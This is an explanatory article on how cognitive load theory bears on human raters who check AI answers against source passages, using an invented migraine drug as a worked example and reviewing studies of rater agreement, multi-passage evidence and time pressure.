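# Cognitive load theory and human raters who check AI answers against source passages

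## The checking task and the basics of cognitive load theory

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, pay people to check what the models write. In one common form of checking, a person reads a generated answer alongside source passages and decides whether the passages support it. The same person or someone else may also judge whether the answer could harm a user who relied on it. Developers use these judgments to compare models and to find out how far they can trust automatic checkers.

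Cognitive load theory comes from research on classroom learning. It holds that people can handle only a few new, connected pieces of information at once, and that poorly arranged material wastes some of this capacity. Somebody checking an answer against several source texts on one screen is much like a pupil studying a diagram with its explanation on a separate page. The theory therefore predicts where checkers will make mistakes and what would help them, although the experiments behind it measured how much pupils learned, whereas a checker's task is to judge an answer.

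### What the rater does

A rater is someone whom a developer or researcher pays or recruits to judge model outputs. A passage is a piece of source text that accompanies an answer, and a claim is one checkable statement in the answer, usually a clause or a sentence. The rater's screen typically shows the user's question, the answer, the passages and a form for the verdict.

Checking interfaces vary in layout. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025), a study of how well cited articles support Wikipedia's sentences, raters saw the full text of the cited article on the left and a list of claims on the right. For each claim, they picked up to three sentences from the article that together gave the strongest evidence for or against it, then entered a support score. In *DeepFact* (2026), which deals with long research reports, the interface showed the report's sentences on the left and fields for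 a verdict and a short justification on the right, with the label definitions nearby. Its designers wanted to reduce cognitive overload.

In *VetScore* (2026), Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues asked 18 veterinarians, veterinary students and recent graduates to check answers about animal medicine. For each short stretch of an answer, raters saw the source excerpts with their titles, the topic of the user's question and a list of claims, and answered yes or no for each claim. They saw the topic instead of the original question because the full question made the task harder. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) has the smallest version of the task, in which a human judge read one sentence of an answer and one cited passage, and chose between full, partial and no support.

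The rater first reads a claim and works out what it refers to. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) give the example "He was 25 years old", which nobody can check without knowing who "he" is and which moment the sentence describes. Next the rater searches the passages for text that bears on the claim and compares the two, element by element, allowing for reasonable inference. The rater then makes a decision and fits it to the labels on the form, and moves on to the next claim while remembering the verdict and perhaps some of the evidence. At the end, a person or a program combines the verdicts into a judgement on the whole answer. Some projects add steps. The guidelines in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) had raters judge the quality of the response and set aside sentences that need no citation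 before they judged support.

### A constructed example

Dalvorin is an invented medicine. A user with moderate kidney disease asks a chatbot whether Dalvorin would be suitable for migraine, and at what dose. The chatbot's answer comes with four passages:

- Passage A, from the leaflet in the box: "Dalvorin tablets prevent migraine in adults. The usual dose is 40 mg once a day. Take the tablet with food."
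- Passage B, from a trial report: "For 12 weeks, 600 adults with healthy kidneys took 80 mg of Dalvorin a day. Their migraine days fell from eight a month to five."
- Passage C, from a kidney clinic's guidance: "Adults with moderate kidney disease can take Dalvorin, but their bodies clear it slowly. Test their kidney function every three months."
- Passage D, from a pharmacy's website: "Dalvorin prevents migraine in adults. Take it with food. The most common side effect is drowsiness."

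The answer consists of six claims.

| Claim | Supporting passages | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Dalvorin prevents migraine in adults. | A, D | Supported |
| 2. Patients should take it with food. | A, D | Supported |
| 3. In a 12-week trial, patients' migraine days fell from eight a month to five. | B | Supported |
| 4. The most common side effect is drowsiness. | D | Supported |
| 5. Adults with moderate kidney disease can take 80 mg a day. | None | Not supported |
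| 6. These patients need a kidney function test every three months. | C | Supported |

Claim 5 takes its dose from passage B and its patient group from passage C. A rater who scans the passages for "80 mg" and "moderate kidney disease" will find both. To catch the error, the rater has to compare the two passages and notice that everyone in the trial had healthy kidneys and that the clinic's guidance gives no dose. The rater also has to check that nothing in passages A and D supports the claim. The mistake matters because a drug may build up in a body that clears it slowly.

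A claim can legitimately join passages. Rashkin and colleagues allow the evidence for a sentence to have several parts, and they accept inferences such as working out a musician's age from a birth date and an album's release date. Other projects are stricter. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) counts a sentence as supported only if each document it cites fully supports it alone, so a sentence that two documents support only jointly gets no credit. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared evaluation in which the assessors, from the US standards agency NIST, looked only at the first document that a sentence cites. Claim 5 falls short of full support under all of these rules, but a correct claim that draws on two passages could pass in one project and fail in another.

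### Faithfulness, truth and safety

An answer is faithful if it contains only what its passages support, whether or not the passages are true. Rashkin and colleagues pass a sentence s if an ordinary reader would affirm "According to P, s", where P is the evidence. They leave the quality of the source to other measures.

Whether a claim is faithful to its sources is a separate question from whether it is true. If a later trial found that 80 mg is fine for people with moderate kidney disease, claim 5 would be true but still unfaithful to these four passages. If the pharmacy's website were wrong about drowsiness, claim 4 would be false but still faithful. Kartáč and colleagues told their raters to answer no to a true claim that the excerpts do not support, and yes to a supported claim even if they suspected the source was wrong. Experts who follow that instruction have to put aside part of what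 they know. *DeepFact* separates faithfulness from truth less sharply, because it counts a sentence as "Supported" only if no equally or more credible source contradicts it. A rater who applies that definition also has to weigh the sources against each other.

A safety judgement assesses whether an answer could cause harm if a user relied on it. This is also separate from faithfulness. If the leaflet had misprinted 40 mg as 400 mg, an answer that repeated the misprint would be faithful but dangerous. Kartáč and colleagues separated the two questions by running a second task without the excerpts. Raters scored each claim from 1 (no clinical consequence) to 5 (direct patient harm) according to what could happen if the claim were wrong and a vet acted on it. Under their guidelines, a specific dose scores 5, an interval between monitoring tests scores 4 and a trial's overall response rate scores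 3. This task is narrower than a safety judgement on a whole answer, because raters assume the claim is wrong without checking whether it is.

How much a single bad claim counts depends on how the project combines the verdicts. For the Dalvorin answer, three existing rules give three quite different results:

- In *HAGRID* (2023), an answer passes only if every sentence in it passes. The Dalvorin answer fails.
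- Upadhyay and colleagues give full support a weight of 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0, and one of their two measures averages these weights over all the sentences of the answer. Suppose that claim 5 cites the trial report and the assessor calls this partial support. The answer then scores 5.5 out of 6, or 0.92.
- Kartáč and colleagues weight each claim by its harm score raised to the power 2.426, a value that gives the most harmful claims half the total weight when all five levels are equally common. With harm scores of 4, 3, 3, 3, 5 and 4 for the six claims, claim 5 carries about 33% of the weight, and the answer scores 0.67.

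In these projects, the rater judges single sentences or claims, and a fixed rule combines the verdicts. When the form asks for one verdict on the whole answer, the rater has to remember the earlier verdicts and combine them mentally.

### Working memory, schemas and load

John Sweller, an educational psychologist at the University of New South Wales, developed cognitive load theory in the 1980s from experiments on problem solving. In *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving* (1988), the first full account of the theory, he argued that people who solve a problem by repeatedly comparing its current state with the goal use so much mental capacity that they have little left for learning.

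This capacity belongs to working memory, the small store in which a person holds and combines information while thinking. By common estimates, it holds five to nine items for no more than about 20 seconds, and fewer if the person has to combine or contrast them. Long-term memory has no known limit of this kind. The schema links the two stores. It is an organised body of knowledge in long-term memory that a person can hold in working memory as one unit.

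Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (2019), in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*, stress that the limits of working memory apply to new material and effectively disappear for familiar, organised material. They give the example of the printed word "characteristics", which a fluent reader takes in as a single item but someone just learning to read English sees as a row of separate squiggles. They also cite Adriaan de Groot's 1946 research on chess, which traced strong players' skill to the board positions they remembered and the best moves for each.

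Two raters checking the same Dalvorin answer can therefore have different cognitive loads. A kidney nurse probably has a schema that links poor kidney function, slow clearance and a lower dose, so claim 5 would immediately look odd. A rater without medical training has to keep the dose, the trial's patients and the clinic's guidance in mind as separate items. The nurse's schema helps only partly, because what these particular passages do and do not support is new to every rater.

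The theory divides the load on working memory by its source. Intrinsic load comes from the complexity of the material, given what the person already knows. It depends on element interactivity, which is how many pieces of information a person must hold in mind at once because each depends on the others. According to Sweller and colleagues, a teacher can change intrinsic load only by changing what the learner must learn or how much they already know. A rating project would have to ask for a different verdict, or hire or train different raters.

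Extraneous load comes from how the material is presented or the task is set up. If the Dalvorin passages were in four separate tabs, a rater would have to remember passage B while opening passage C, an effort unrelated to what the passages say about kidneys or doses. Two causes of extraneous load are especially relevant to raters. Split attention is the need to combine sources that make sense only together but appear apart, and redundancy is the need to process sources that repeat each other, as passages A and D partly do. Extraneous load is the part of the load that a designer can remove without changing the question the rater answers.

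Older accounts of the theory list a third type, germane load, which learning itself requires. In 1998 Sweller and his co-authors treated it as an addition to the total that could take the place of extraneous load. They dropped this view in their 2019 article because numerous experiments had found that reducing extraneous load lowered the total. Suppose a task has four units of intrinsic load and four of extraneous load, and a better layout removes two of the extraneous units. If germane load simply filled the free space, the total would stay at eight. On the 2019 account, only intrinsic and extraneous load count toward the total, so it falls to six. "Germane" now describes how the learner can redirect the two freed units of capacity to the material itself. A rater would ideally use that capacity to compare the claim with the passage.

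### Agreement and accuracy

Researchers judge the quality of raters' work mainly by agreement, which is how often raters give the same verdict, and accuracy, which is how often a rater's verdict matches an answer known to be right. Suppose two raters check the Dalvorin answer and both mark all six claims as supported. Both are wrong about claim 5, so their agreement is 100% but each rater's accuracy is 83% (five out of six).

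Plain percentages flatter raters when one verdict is much more common than the other, which is the usual situation when most claims in an answer are sound. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give the case of two people who sort items at random, each putting 95% of them in one category and 5% in the other. They will agree on 90.5% of the items by luck alone. For this reason researchers usually report a figure that corrects for chance. The best known, Cohen's kappa, compares two raters:

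kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. In the 95% case, two raters who agreed on 90% of the items would have a kappa of about −0.05. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. James (2026) explains in *Counting on Consensus* that alpha can handle any number of raters, graded scales and missing verdicts. Kartáč and colleagues obtained an alpha of 0.623 for judgments of support and 0.462 for scores of potential harm. The harm value was lower partly because raters differed systematically in how they used the scale.

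Correcting agreement for chance does not account for errors that raters share. For example, two raters might check 100 claims, of which 80 are sound, 10 are plain fabrications and 10 are false combinations like claim 5. If both raters reject the fabrications but accept everything else, their kappa is 1, but their accuracy is 90% and they have missed half of the unsupported claims. Artstein and Poesio point out more generally that two observers can share a prejudice and both be wrong.

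If cognitive overload leads raters to use the same shortcut, such as looking for matching words, they will accept the same false combinations and agree closely. James warns that tight deadlines also encourage superficial judgements and may raise agreement for the wrong reasons. Low agreement is hard to interpret too, since it can reflect real ambiguity in the material as well as carelessness.

Measuring raters' accuracy requires test claims whose correct verdicts are already established. A common method is to hide these claims, called known-answer items, among the real ones. The choice of items affects the measured accuracy. If the hidden items were all fabrications, the two raters in the example would score 100%, and the test would not show that they miss every false combination.

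## Why evidence spread over several passages is harder to check

Claims 2 and 5 in the Dalvorin answer are each one short sentence, and the rater checks them against the same four passages. Checking claim 2 (take it with food) takes a few seconds, but even a careful reader can get claim 5 (80 mg a day for people with kidney disease) wrong. Cognitive load theory explains this difference by element interactivity.

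### Interactivity and length

An element is anything a person has to process to do a task, such as a dose, a patient group or the meaning of a word. In Sweller's 1994 definition, which Matuschak quotes in the online note *Element interactivity*, elements interact "if they must be assimilated simultaneously" and do not interact if a person can take them in one after another.

This definition does not depend on the amount of reading. If the leaflet in passage A were ten pages long, a rater would need more time to check claim 2, but could keep one short question in mind and forget every sentence that didn't answer it. Passages B and C together have fewer than 50 words, yet to check claim 5 the rater has to keep four things in mind at once: the claim's dose, the claim's patient group, the fact that the people who took that dose in the trial had healthy kidneys, and the fact that the clinic's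 guidance gives no dose. If the rater forgets any one of these, the claim looks supported.

Evidence in two passages does not always interact. In "The usual dose is 40 mg, and the most common side effect is drowsiness," the first half comes from passage A and the second from passage D. The rater can check each half separately and needs to remember only the first verdict while checking the second. Claim 5, by contrast, links a dose to a group of patients, and no passage contains that link.

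The number of elements also depends on the rater. Sweller and colleagues regard measures of complexity as largely useless if they ignore what the person already knows. *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity* (Chen, Paas and Sweller, 2023) likewise bases element interactivity on both the structure of the material and the person's knowledge. Any count is therefore an estimate for a particular kind of rater. This makes the theory harder to disprove, because anyone who finds an unexpected error can explain it by adding elements to the count afterwards. A fair test has to fix the count before the raters start.

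### Counting the comparisons

A rater checking six claims against four passages has 24 claim-passage pairs to consider. If each claim rests on a single passage, the rater can check the pairs one at a time without having to remember the earlier ones. Doubling the passages to eight makes 48 pairs and roughly doubles the reading.

The count grows much faster if passages can support a claim together. Each of the four passages is then either part of the support or not, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible sets, or 15 without the empty set. For six claims, that makes 90 combinations of a claim and a set of passages. With n passages, each claim has 2ⁿ − 1 possible sets, so ten passages give 1,023 sets per claim.

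No rater works through all 90 combinations. A rater checking claim 5 can rule out at a glance any passage that mentions neither kidneys nor doses. And unless the passages contradict one another, a claim that all four together fail to support isn't supported by any smaller set either. The rater could therefore make one comparison per claim instead of 15, but that comparison involves all four passages and so has the most elements. The 15 sets are the combinations that could support a claim, but their number doesn't measure load, which depends on how much the rater has to hold in mind during any one comparison.

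### The cost of finding nothing

A rater checking claim 4 can stop after finding the one sentence in passage D that settles it, but no single sentence settles claim 5. If exactly one of n passages supports a claim and the passages come in random order, the rater reads an average of (n + 1)/2 passages to find it, or 2.5 out of four and 5.5 out of ten. To conclude that nothing supports a claim, the rater has to read all the passages and then consider whether some combination of them supports it.

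A contradiction is easier to establish, since one conflicting sentence is enough. But most unsupported claims lack evidence either way. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, had three people check 320 claims from model answers against up to ten search results each. They found no clear support for 144 claims. In 128 of these, the search results neither supported nor contradicted some part of the claim. The results plainly contradicted only nine claims.

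Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) built the asymmetry into their procedure in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*. Three professional raters checked claims from Japanese chatbot answers against up to ten web pages per claim. They opened the pages in a fixed order, stopped as soon as they could judge, and took about three minutes per claim on average. When their verdicts differed, "supported" or "refuted" overrode "not enough information", because those verdicts came with a passage as proof. One rater who found evidence could overrule two who had found none. The rule makes sense if raters often choose "not enough information" because they missed something. But with a claim like number 5, it could let one rater who mistook a false combination for support decide the label.

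Researchers built three datasets in 2020 and 2021 to train and test automatic fact-checkers, and the same label caused problems in all three. The systems of that time are obsolete, but the records of how people did the checking are still useful.

- Ostrowski, Arora and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Hop Fact Checking of Political Claims*, gave up their "not enough evidence" label because raters seldom used it and disagreed about it when they did.
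- Jiang, Bordia and colleagues (2020), in *HoVer*, found that a fresh rater's labels matched the majority on only 63% of 100 claims. When they merged "refuted" and "not enough information" into "not supported", the figure rose to 90%.
- Aly, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *FEVEROUS*, looked at the claims on which two raters disagreed. In a third of these cases one rater had chosen "not enough information", although the label applies to only about 5% of the dataset.

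The causes vary. Raters in *HoVer* had the relevant evidence in front of them but found it hard to work out what a gap in it implied. Aly and colleagues' raters had to find the evidence in Wikipedia themselves, so a "not enough information" verdict could mean that their search had failed.

Confirming that a claim is supported can also take effort. Aly and colleagues required evidence for every part of a claim before a rater could mark it as supported, whereas evidence against one part was enough to refute it. A rater checking a long claim therefore has to keep track of which parts already have support.

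### Four predictions

The definition and the counts lead to four predictions about raters, each of which could turn out to be wrong.

| Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| When each claim rests on one passage, extra passages cost raters mainly time. | Raters with plenty of time make many more errors when the screen holds more irrelevant passages. |
| Errors rise when raters have to combine passages. | Accuracy stays level as the number of passages to combine grows and the total amount of text stays the same. |
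| The errors that raters miss cluster in claims that join passages. | Raters miss plain fabrications as often as false combinations. |
| Prior knowledge weakens all three effects. | Experts lose as much time and accuracy as novices do. |

### Extra passages

Some evidence goes against the prediction that extra text mainly adds time. In *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a test of question answering over a large set of documents, three people answered questions from a random sample of 30. When they had the whole collection instead of only the relevant pages, their average time rose by about 64% and their average score fell from 51.1 to 34.6. All three had helped to write questions for the test and knew the documents in general terms.

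The prediction probably holds only when the rater can read everything. That is possible with four passages on a screen, but a rater searching a whole collection may never reach the right page. Even when raters can read everything, long sessions add strain that the count of elements does not include, and the experts in *DeepFact* did worse as the reports they were checking grew longer.

Niwa and colleagues ran an experiment with a suitable design, but on six language models rather than human raters. On a measure that averages performance over the three possible verdicts, the models scored between 0.69 and 0.77 when given only the passage that decided the verdict. They scored between 0.46 and 0.71 when given extracts from up to ten pages, one of which contained the same passage. The two strongest models scored only slightly lower when they had to choose among pages. Repeating the experiment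 with human raters and recording their times would test the prediction directly.

### Combining passages

*HoVer* comes closest to testing whether combining evidence from several passages causes errors. Each of its claims rests on two, three or four Wikipedia articles. To make a claim depend on another article, Jiang and colleagues had workers replace a name with a description that only that article could explain. For example, "Patrick Carpentier" became "The Rookie of The Year in the 1997 CART season". The researchers gave people unlimited time to check a sample of 100 claims and measured how well they did.

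| | Two articles | Three articles | Four articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict, given the right articles | 92.6% | 88.4% | 87.2% |
| Found exactly the right articles | 85.0% | 82.4% | 65.8% |
| Picked exactly the right evidence sentences | 75.0% | 73.5% | 42.1% |
| Average claim length (words and punctuation marks) | 19.0 | 24.2 | 31.6 |

Verdict accuracy falls as predicted, but only from 92.6% to 87.2%. If the 100 claims were spread evenly over the three levels, that is a difference of about two claims. Claims that draw on more articles are also longer, so these figures don't separate the effect of length from the effect of combining evidence.

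The evidence row falls more steeply partly because the chance of finding every sentence shrinks as the number of sentences grows. A person who has an 87% chance of finding each sentence finds both of two sentences 75% of the time, all of three 65% of the time, and all of four 56% of the time. The observed 73.5% is higher than these predictions and the observed 42.1% is lower, but a sample of 100 is too small to show why. The comparison suggests that people lost more accuracy in finding scattered evidence than in reasoning about it once they had it.

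Under the exact definition of interactivity, we would expect a modest drop here. A reader can look up the 1997 rookie, replace the description with the name, and then check the rest of the claim. Each step involves only a couple of elements, however many articles the claim draws on. Claim 5 cannot be broken into steps like these.

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* reports a result that seems to contradict the prediction. Three raters judged the same 250 answers from early AI search engines. They first decided whether each cited web page supported a sentence. If a sentence had several citations, they then decided whether the pages together gave full support. If combining pages is harder, raters should have agreed less on the second task, but pairs of raters agreed on 82.0% of the verdicts on single citations and 82.2% of the verdicts on the combined pages.

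However, the two questions differed in more than the number of pages. For a single page, raters chose between full, partial and no support, with a few further options for unusual cases, but the question about the combined pages was essentially yes or no. Fewer options make chance agreement more likely. If raters had used three options equally often for single pages and two for combined pages, the same agreement percentages would correspond to kappas of about 0.73 and 0.64. Raters also judged the combined pages after going through them one by one, so they had already done most of the work.

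Many of the sentences may also not have required raters to combine information from different sources. The study's example of joint support is a sentence about cycling, where one page covers heart health and another covers cholesterol. A rater can check those two facts separately, like the 40 mg dose and the drowsiness. The near-equal percentages are therefore evidence against the idea that two sources are always harder to check than one, but they don't show how hard it is to check a claim that depends on the relation between sources.

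How much this matters depends on how often models write claims that combine several passages. *FactCG* (2025) used GPT-4o to trace the links between facts behind supported claims in model-written text. In question answering, 51.1% of the claims needed one link, 32.9% two, and about 16% three or more. The linked facts can be in the same passage, so the share of claims that combine separate passages is probably well below half. The analysis left out unsupported claims, so the figures do not measure how often models combine facts incorrectly.

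### Where raters go wrong

Aly and colleagues had more than one rater check about 8,500 of the claims in *FEVEROUS*. Agreement on the verdict, corrected for chance, was 0.65. It rose to 0.92 for the 42% of claims where the raters had picked out identical evidence. Aly and colleagues concluded that most disagreement came from the search for evidence. But the claims with identical evidence may have been the easiest, so the gap could overstate how much raters would gain from being given the right sentences.

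They also examined the cases where raters reached opposite verdicts. Some raters had miscounted the cells in a large table, failed to find the relevant page or made accidental slips. Others had overlooked one false detail in a long claim. That last mistake resembles accepting claim 5, although the false detail need not involve two sources.

Ostrowski and colleagues recorded an alpha of 0.638 for verdicts and 0.437 for the choice of evidence sentences. Their raters worked from articles by professional fact-checkers, which discuss whether the claim is true, so two people could easily reach the same verdict using different sentences. Many articles also contained several sets of sentences that would each have been sufficient. Low agreement on sentences therefore does not prove that raters made errors. Agreement was higher for shorter articles, which took less reading and required fewer links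 between sentences. Either difference could explain the higher agreement, and the study did not separate the two.

In *VERISCORE*, three raters agreed completely on 82% of 50 claims, with a kappa of 0.73. Song and colleagues traced the nine disagreements to four causes:

- plain mistakes, such as misreading a name
- different interpretations of the wording, such as "can" in the claim and "could" in the evidence
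- long and complex claims
- indirect evidence, where one rater had missed the connection between the claim and the search result

The long claims and the missed connections fit the theory, but misread names and ambiguous wording can occur with a single short passage. Nine cases are also too few to show which cause is most common.

Raters seem to have some sense of when they are struggling. In *VeriTrail* (2025), freelancers checked claims against nine or ten articles. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.68 for the 56% of claims on which no rater reported being unsure, and 0.38 for the rest. One author also labelled every claim, and replaced the raters' verdict where they had misapplied the instructions or missed relevant evidence.

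All these figures measure disagreement between raters. When every rater accepts a claim that wrongly combines information from several passages, the case isn't counted as a disagreement, so studies of agreement probably undercount the mistakes that the theory predicts.

To test this directly, a researcher would need to mix two kinds of claims known to be false, plain fabrications and false combinations of passages, in with sound claims. The researcher would keep the two kinds similar in length and the total amount of text constant, then compare how many of each the raters missed. None of the studies above did this. They give reasonable support to the idea that scattered evidence is hard to find and weaker support to the idea that combining it causes errors. They offer almost no evidence for or against the idea that missed errors cluster in claims that join passages.

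### What the rater already knows

The prediction about prior knowledge is the least tested of the four because none of these studies gave experts and novices the same claims and compared their errors. *OfficeQA Pro* found that people who knew the documents still lost accuracy in the larger collection, but it did not test newcomers, who might have lost more.

More specifically, if the theory is right, experts should do much better than other raters at catching false combinations that conflict with their knowledge, but only slightly better at catching plausible ones. Claim 5 looks odd to a kidney nurse straight away. But suppose the answer also said, "In the 12-week trial, the most common side effect was drowsiness." This sentence takes the trial from passage B and the side effect from passage D, and no passage supports the combination. It wouldn't strike the nurse as odd, because drowsiness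 is a plausible side effect and trials usually report side effects. To catch the error, the nurse would have to compare the passages just as a rater without medical training would.

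## Whether a theory of classroom learning applies to raters

Cognitive load theory grew out of experiments in which people did a task well but learned almost nothing from it. *The Development of Cognitive Load Theory* (Sweller, 2023) describes puzzles that Sweller and his colleagues gave university students in the early 1980s. The students had to turn one number into another using only two operations, multiplying by 3 and subtracting 69. For example, they could turn 60 into 111 by multiplying once and then subtracting once. Alternating the two operations solved every puzzle, and most students had little difficulty, although some puzzles took ten moves. When the researchers tested them afterwards, very few seemed aware of this rule. Sweller suggests that choosing each move took up the working memory that the students needed to compare it with their earlier moves.

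A rater resembles the student solving the puzzle more than the student taking the test afterwards. The developer needs a correct verdict now, and it makes no difference if the rater has forgotten Dalvorin by the next day. In the puzzle experiments, load apparently prevented learning while leaving performance intact, so evidence that load harms learning is not yet evidence that it harms verdicts. Applying the theory to raters takes an argument with four premises:

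1. Working memory limits raters just as it limits learners.
2. Checking a claim against several passages can exceed those limits.
3. Raters who exceed the limits give wrong verdicts and do not merely work more slowly.
4. Presenting the same material better makes the verdicts accurate again.

Without all four, a better screen might still save time or effort, but the theory would give no reason to expect better verdicts.

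### The limits raters share with learners

Psychologists measured the limits of working memory in the 1950s, decades before anyone used them to design lessons. These limits apply to people in general, so they affect a rater reading a trial report as much as a pupil reading a textbook.

Raters have fewer chances than pupils to ease the load on working memory by building schemas. A pupil studies one subject for months and learns to treat an equation as a single item instead of many separate parts. A rater may move from a migraine medicine to a tax rule and then to a football transfer within half an hour. The subject is new almost every time, so checking doesn't get easier in the same way.

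The rating task, on the other hand, repeats. Sweller and colleagues describe a companion model for planning whole courses, four-component instructional design, which separates the parts of a complex skill that stay the same from those that need fresh reasoning each time. Raters who have judged 500 claims no longer have to think about the labels or the order of the steps, but they still have to work out whether the passages support each new claim. Practice should therefore reduce slips in applying the labels more than errors like accepting claim 5, which applies the 80 mg dose from a trial in people with healthy kidneys to kidney patients.

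Under the same model, complicated background is best taught before a task begins, because studying it during the task would almost certainly overload people, while simple instructions are best given when someone needs them. On a rating project, a long explanation of what counts as a reasonable inference would therefore belong in the training, and short label definitions beside the form.

### Passages that stay on the screen

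A check against several passages is less certain to exceed the limits of working memory, because the rater doesn't have to memorise the passages. Someone listening to a long explanation, by contrast, has to hold the earlier sentences in mind while taking in the next one, because speech disappears soon after it is heard. Cognitive load theorists call such information transient, and they call the resulting loss of learning the transient information effect.

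Leahy and Sweller demonstrated it in 2011 while studying the well-known finding that people learn more from a diagram when the explanation is spoken rather than written. In their first experiment, the written version worked better. The researchers suspected that the spoken text was too long. When they used much shorter text in a second experiment, the spoken version worked better, as usual.

Source passages stay on a rater's screen, so a rater who forgets whether the people in the Dalvorin trial had healthy kidneys can look again, or can copy the dose into a note and then search for the patient group. Critics have long objected that many of the theory's experiments set the learner's pace and allow no notes, which overloads learners in a way that people working at a desk would avoid.

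But rereading helps only a rater who suspects something is missing. A rater who has matched the key words of claim 5 may see no reason to reread, even though the words "healthy kidneys" are still on the screen.

Counting elements doesn't show whether the rater is overloaded either; that would take a measurement of the load itself. Claim 5 has four elements, fewer than the five to nine items that working memory is usually estimated to hold, but that estimate is lower when a person has to compare the items. The rater may also be remembering earlier verdicts or an unfamiliar labelling rule.

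### Measuring load

Researchers most often measure cognitive load by asking people to report it. In 1992 the educational psychologist Fred Paas introduced a nine-point scale on which people rate how much mental effort they have invested. Sweller and colleagues argue that the scale is sensitive to small differences and as valid and reliable as physiological measures, but they acknowledge that researchers have used it inconsistently. Some ask about difficulty instead of effort, and some offer five or seven points. A single rating at the end of a session also comes out higher than the average of ratings after each task, so a project that asked raters about effort after every claim could not compare its figures with one that asked at the end of the day.

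Effort ratings may also reflect interest. In the editorial *Cognitive Load Theory*, Ouwehand, Lespiau and colleagues (2025) summarise a study of middle-school chemistry in which simple assignments, but not complex ones, took more mental effort when the topic interested the pupils less. Raters seldom choose their subjects, so a high effort rating on an easy claim could reflect boredom.

The Paas scale gives one total for intrinsic and extraneous load, while newer questionnaires have separate items for each. Patterson's master's thesis, *Rethinking Cognitive Load* (2025), tested two of these questionnaires on people solving algebra problems and found that they could distinguish the two loads once the items about germane load were removed. But the load scores fell just short of statistical significance as predictors of later test results, whereas scores on a test before the lesson predicted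 those results strongly.

NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that the US space agency developed for people such as pilots, measures six aspects of a task separately: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well people think they did. Educational researchers rarely use it, but it suits paid rating because it distinguishes a hard comparison from a short deadline. The question about performance would be a weak point, because a rater who accepted claim 5 without noticing the problem would report having done well.

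Other methods measure load without asking people to judge their own effort. In a secondary-task experiment, participants do something simple alongside the main task, such as tapping a rhythm with one foot. The more working memory the main task takes, the worse the tapping should become. Sweller and colleagues cite an experiment in which tapping detected the differences in load that the experimenters expected. Critics object that the tapping itself adds load. On a live rating project, this could cause the errors that the researchers wanted to study.

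The pupils of the eye widen as mental load increases, and a camera can record this without interrupting the work. However, one study that Sweller and colleagues cite found this relationship in young adults but not in older ones. Pupils also react to light, so a change from a dark page to a bright one could be mistaken for a drop in load.

None of these methods has a known score at which working memory is full. A researcher can show that using four tabs takes more effort than using one page, but not that either layout exceeds a rater's capacity. The idea that checking an answer against several passages overloads raters is therefore still an inference from the number of elements and the errors people make.

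### Slower work or wrong verdicts

An overloaded person can often slow down and take the material in smaller pieces. In *HoVer*, the accuracy of people with unlimited time fell by only about five percentage points when the number of articles needed to check a claim rose from two to four. If raters have enough time, the main effect of a heavier check may be that it takes longer.

Cognitive load theory offers little guidance on this choice between speed and accuracy. Sweller and colleagues note that the theory shares several principles with mental workload models, which deal with performance at work, citing the psychologist Christopher Wickens as an example. Researchers developed such models for people like pilots and drivers, who must act correctly at the time and may gain nothing from remembering it later.

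These models treat time as part of the load. A common measure divides the time a task requires by the time available. If a careful check of the Dalvorin answer takes 10 minutes and the rater has 8, the ratio is 1.25, and the rater has to skip part of the check. If the rater has 20 minutes, the ratio for the same passages and claims is 0.5.

Raters also manage their own effort. When a check is harder, a rater may concentrate more, take longer or accept a lower standard. A rater who concentrates more can be as accurate with a poor layout as with a good one, with accuracy falling only when a deadline leaves no spare capacity. A comparison of two layouts without a time limit could therefore miss a difference that matters in paid work.

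In Wickens's own model, two activities interfere more when they draw on the same mental resources. Drivers can usually listen to directions while steering, but reading them takes their eyes off the road. A rater has to read the answer, the passages and the guidelines, which all require the same kind of attention, so the rater can switch between them but can't read two at once.

The premise about wrong verdicts needs a condition, then. Overload leads to errors mainly when raters cannot take more time or choose not to.

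### Time limits and pay

Many contracted raters have little time for each task. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) quotes a Guardian investigation in which ten people who trained Google's AI described tightening deadlines. One rater at the contractor GlobalLogic, who worked on Google's Gemini models, said her time per task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15, during which she had to read, fact-check and rate a response of about 500 words, sometimes more.

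Niwa and colleagues' raters took about three minutes per claim. At that pace, a rater could check five claims in 15 minutes, but the Dalvorin answer contains six in just over 50 words. The two jobs differ, since Niwa and colleagues asked raters to search up to ten web pages per claim. Even at one minute per claim, though, a rater could check only 15 claims in 15 minutes and would have no time left to read the response as a whole.

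Salomons (2026), in *digital boss*, describes doing similar work, which included reviewing text from AI models. The software calculated his performance from the time he spent, and it could give a task to someone else if he ran over the expected time. He had previously managed staff and told them to check their work two or three times, and he found that the timers rewarded the opposite.

A survey suggests that such experiences are common. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, covers 160 data workers in the United States. More than half of those who had an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short for accurate work, and 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they had not had adequate training. Both organisations campaign for better conditions, and the survey recorded workers' opinions but did not measure their errors.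 It also covered many kinds of data work besides checking answers against passages. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that results from untimed research projects apply to contract work.

A timer also weakens the advantage of permanent text. A passage may stay on the screen, but a rater who has no time to reread it has to rely on memory, much like someone listening to speech.

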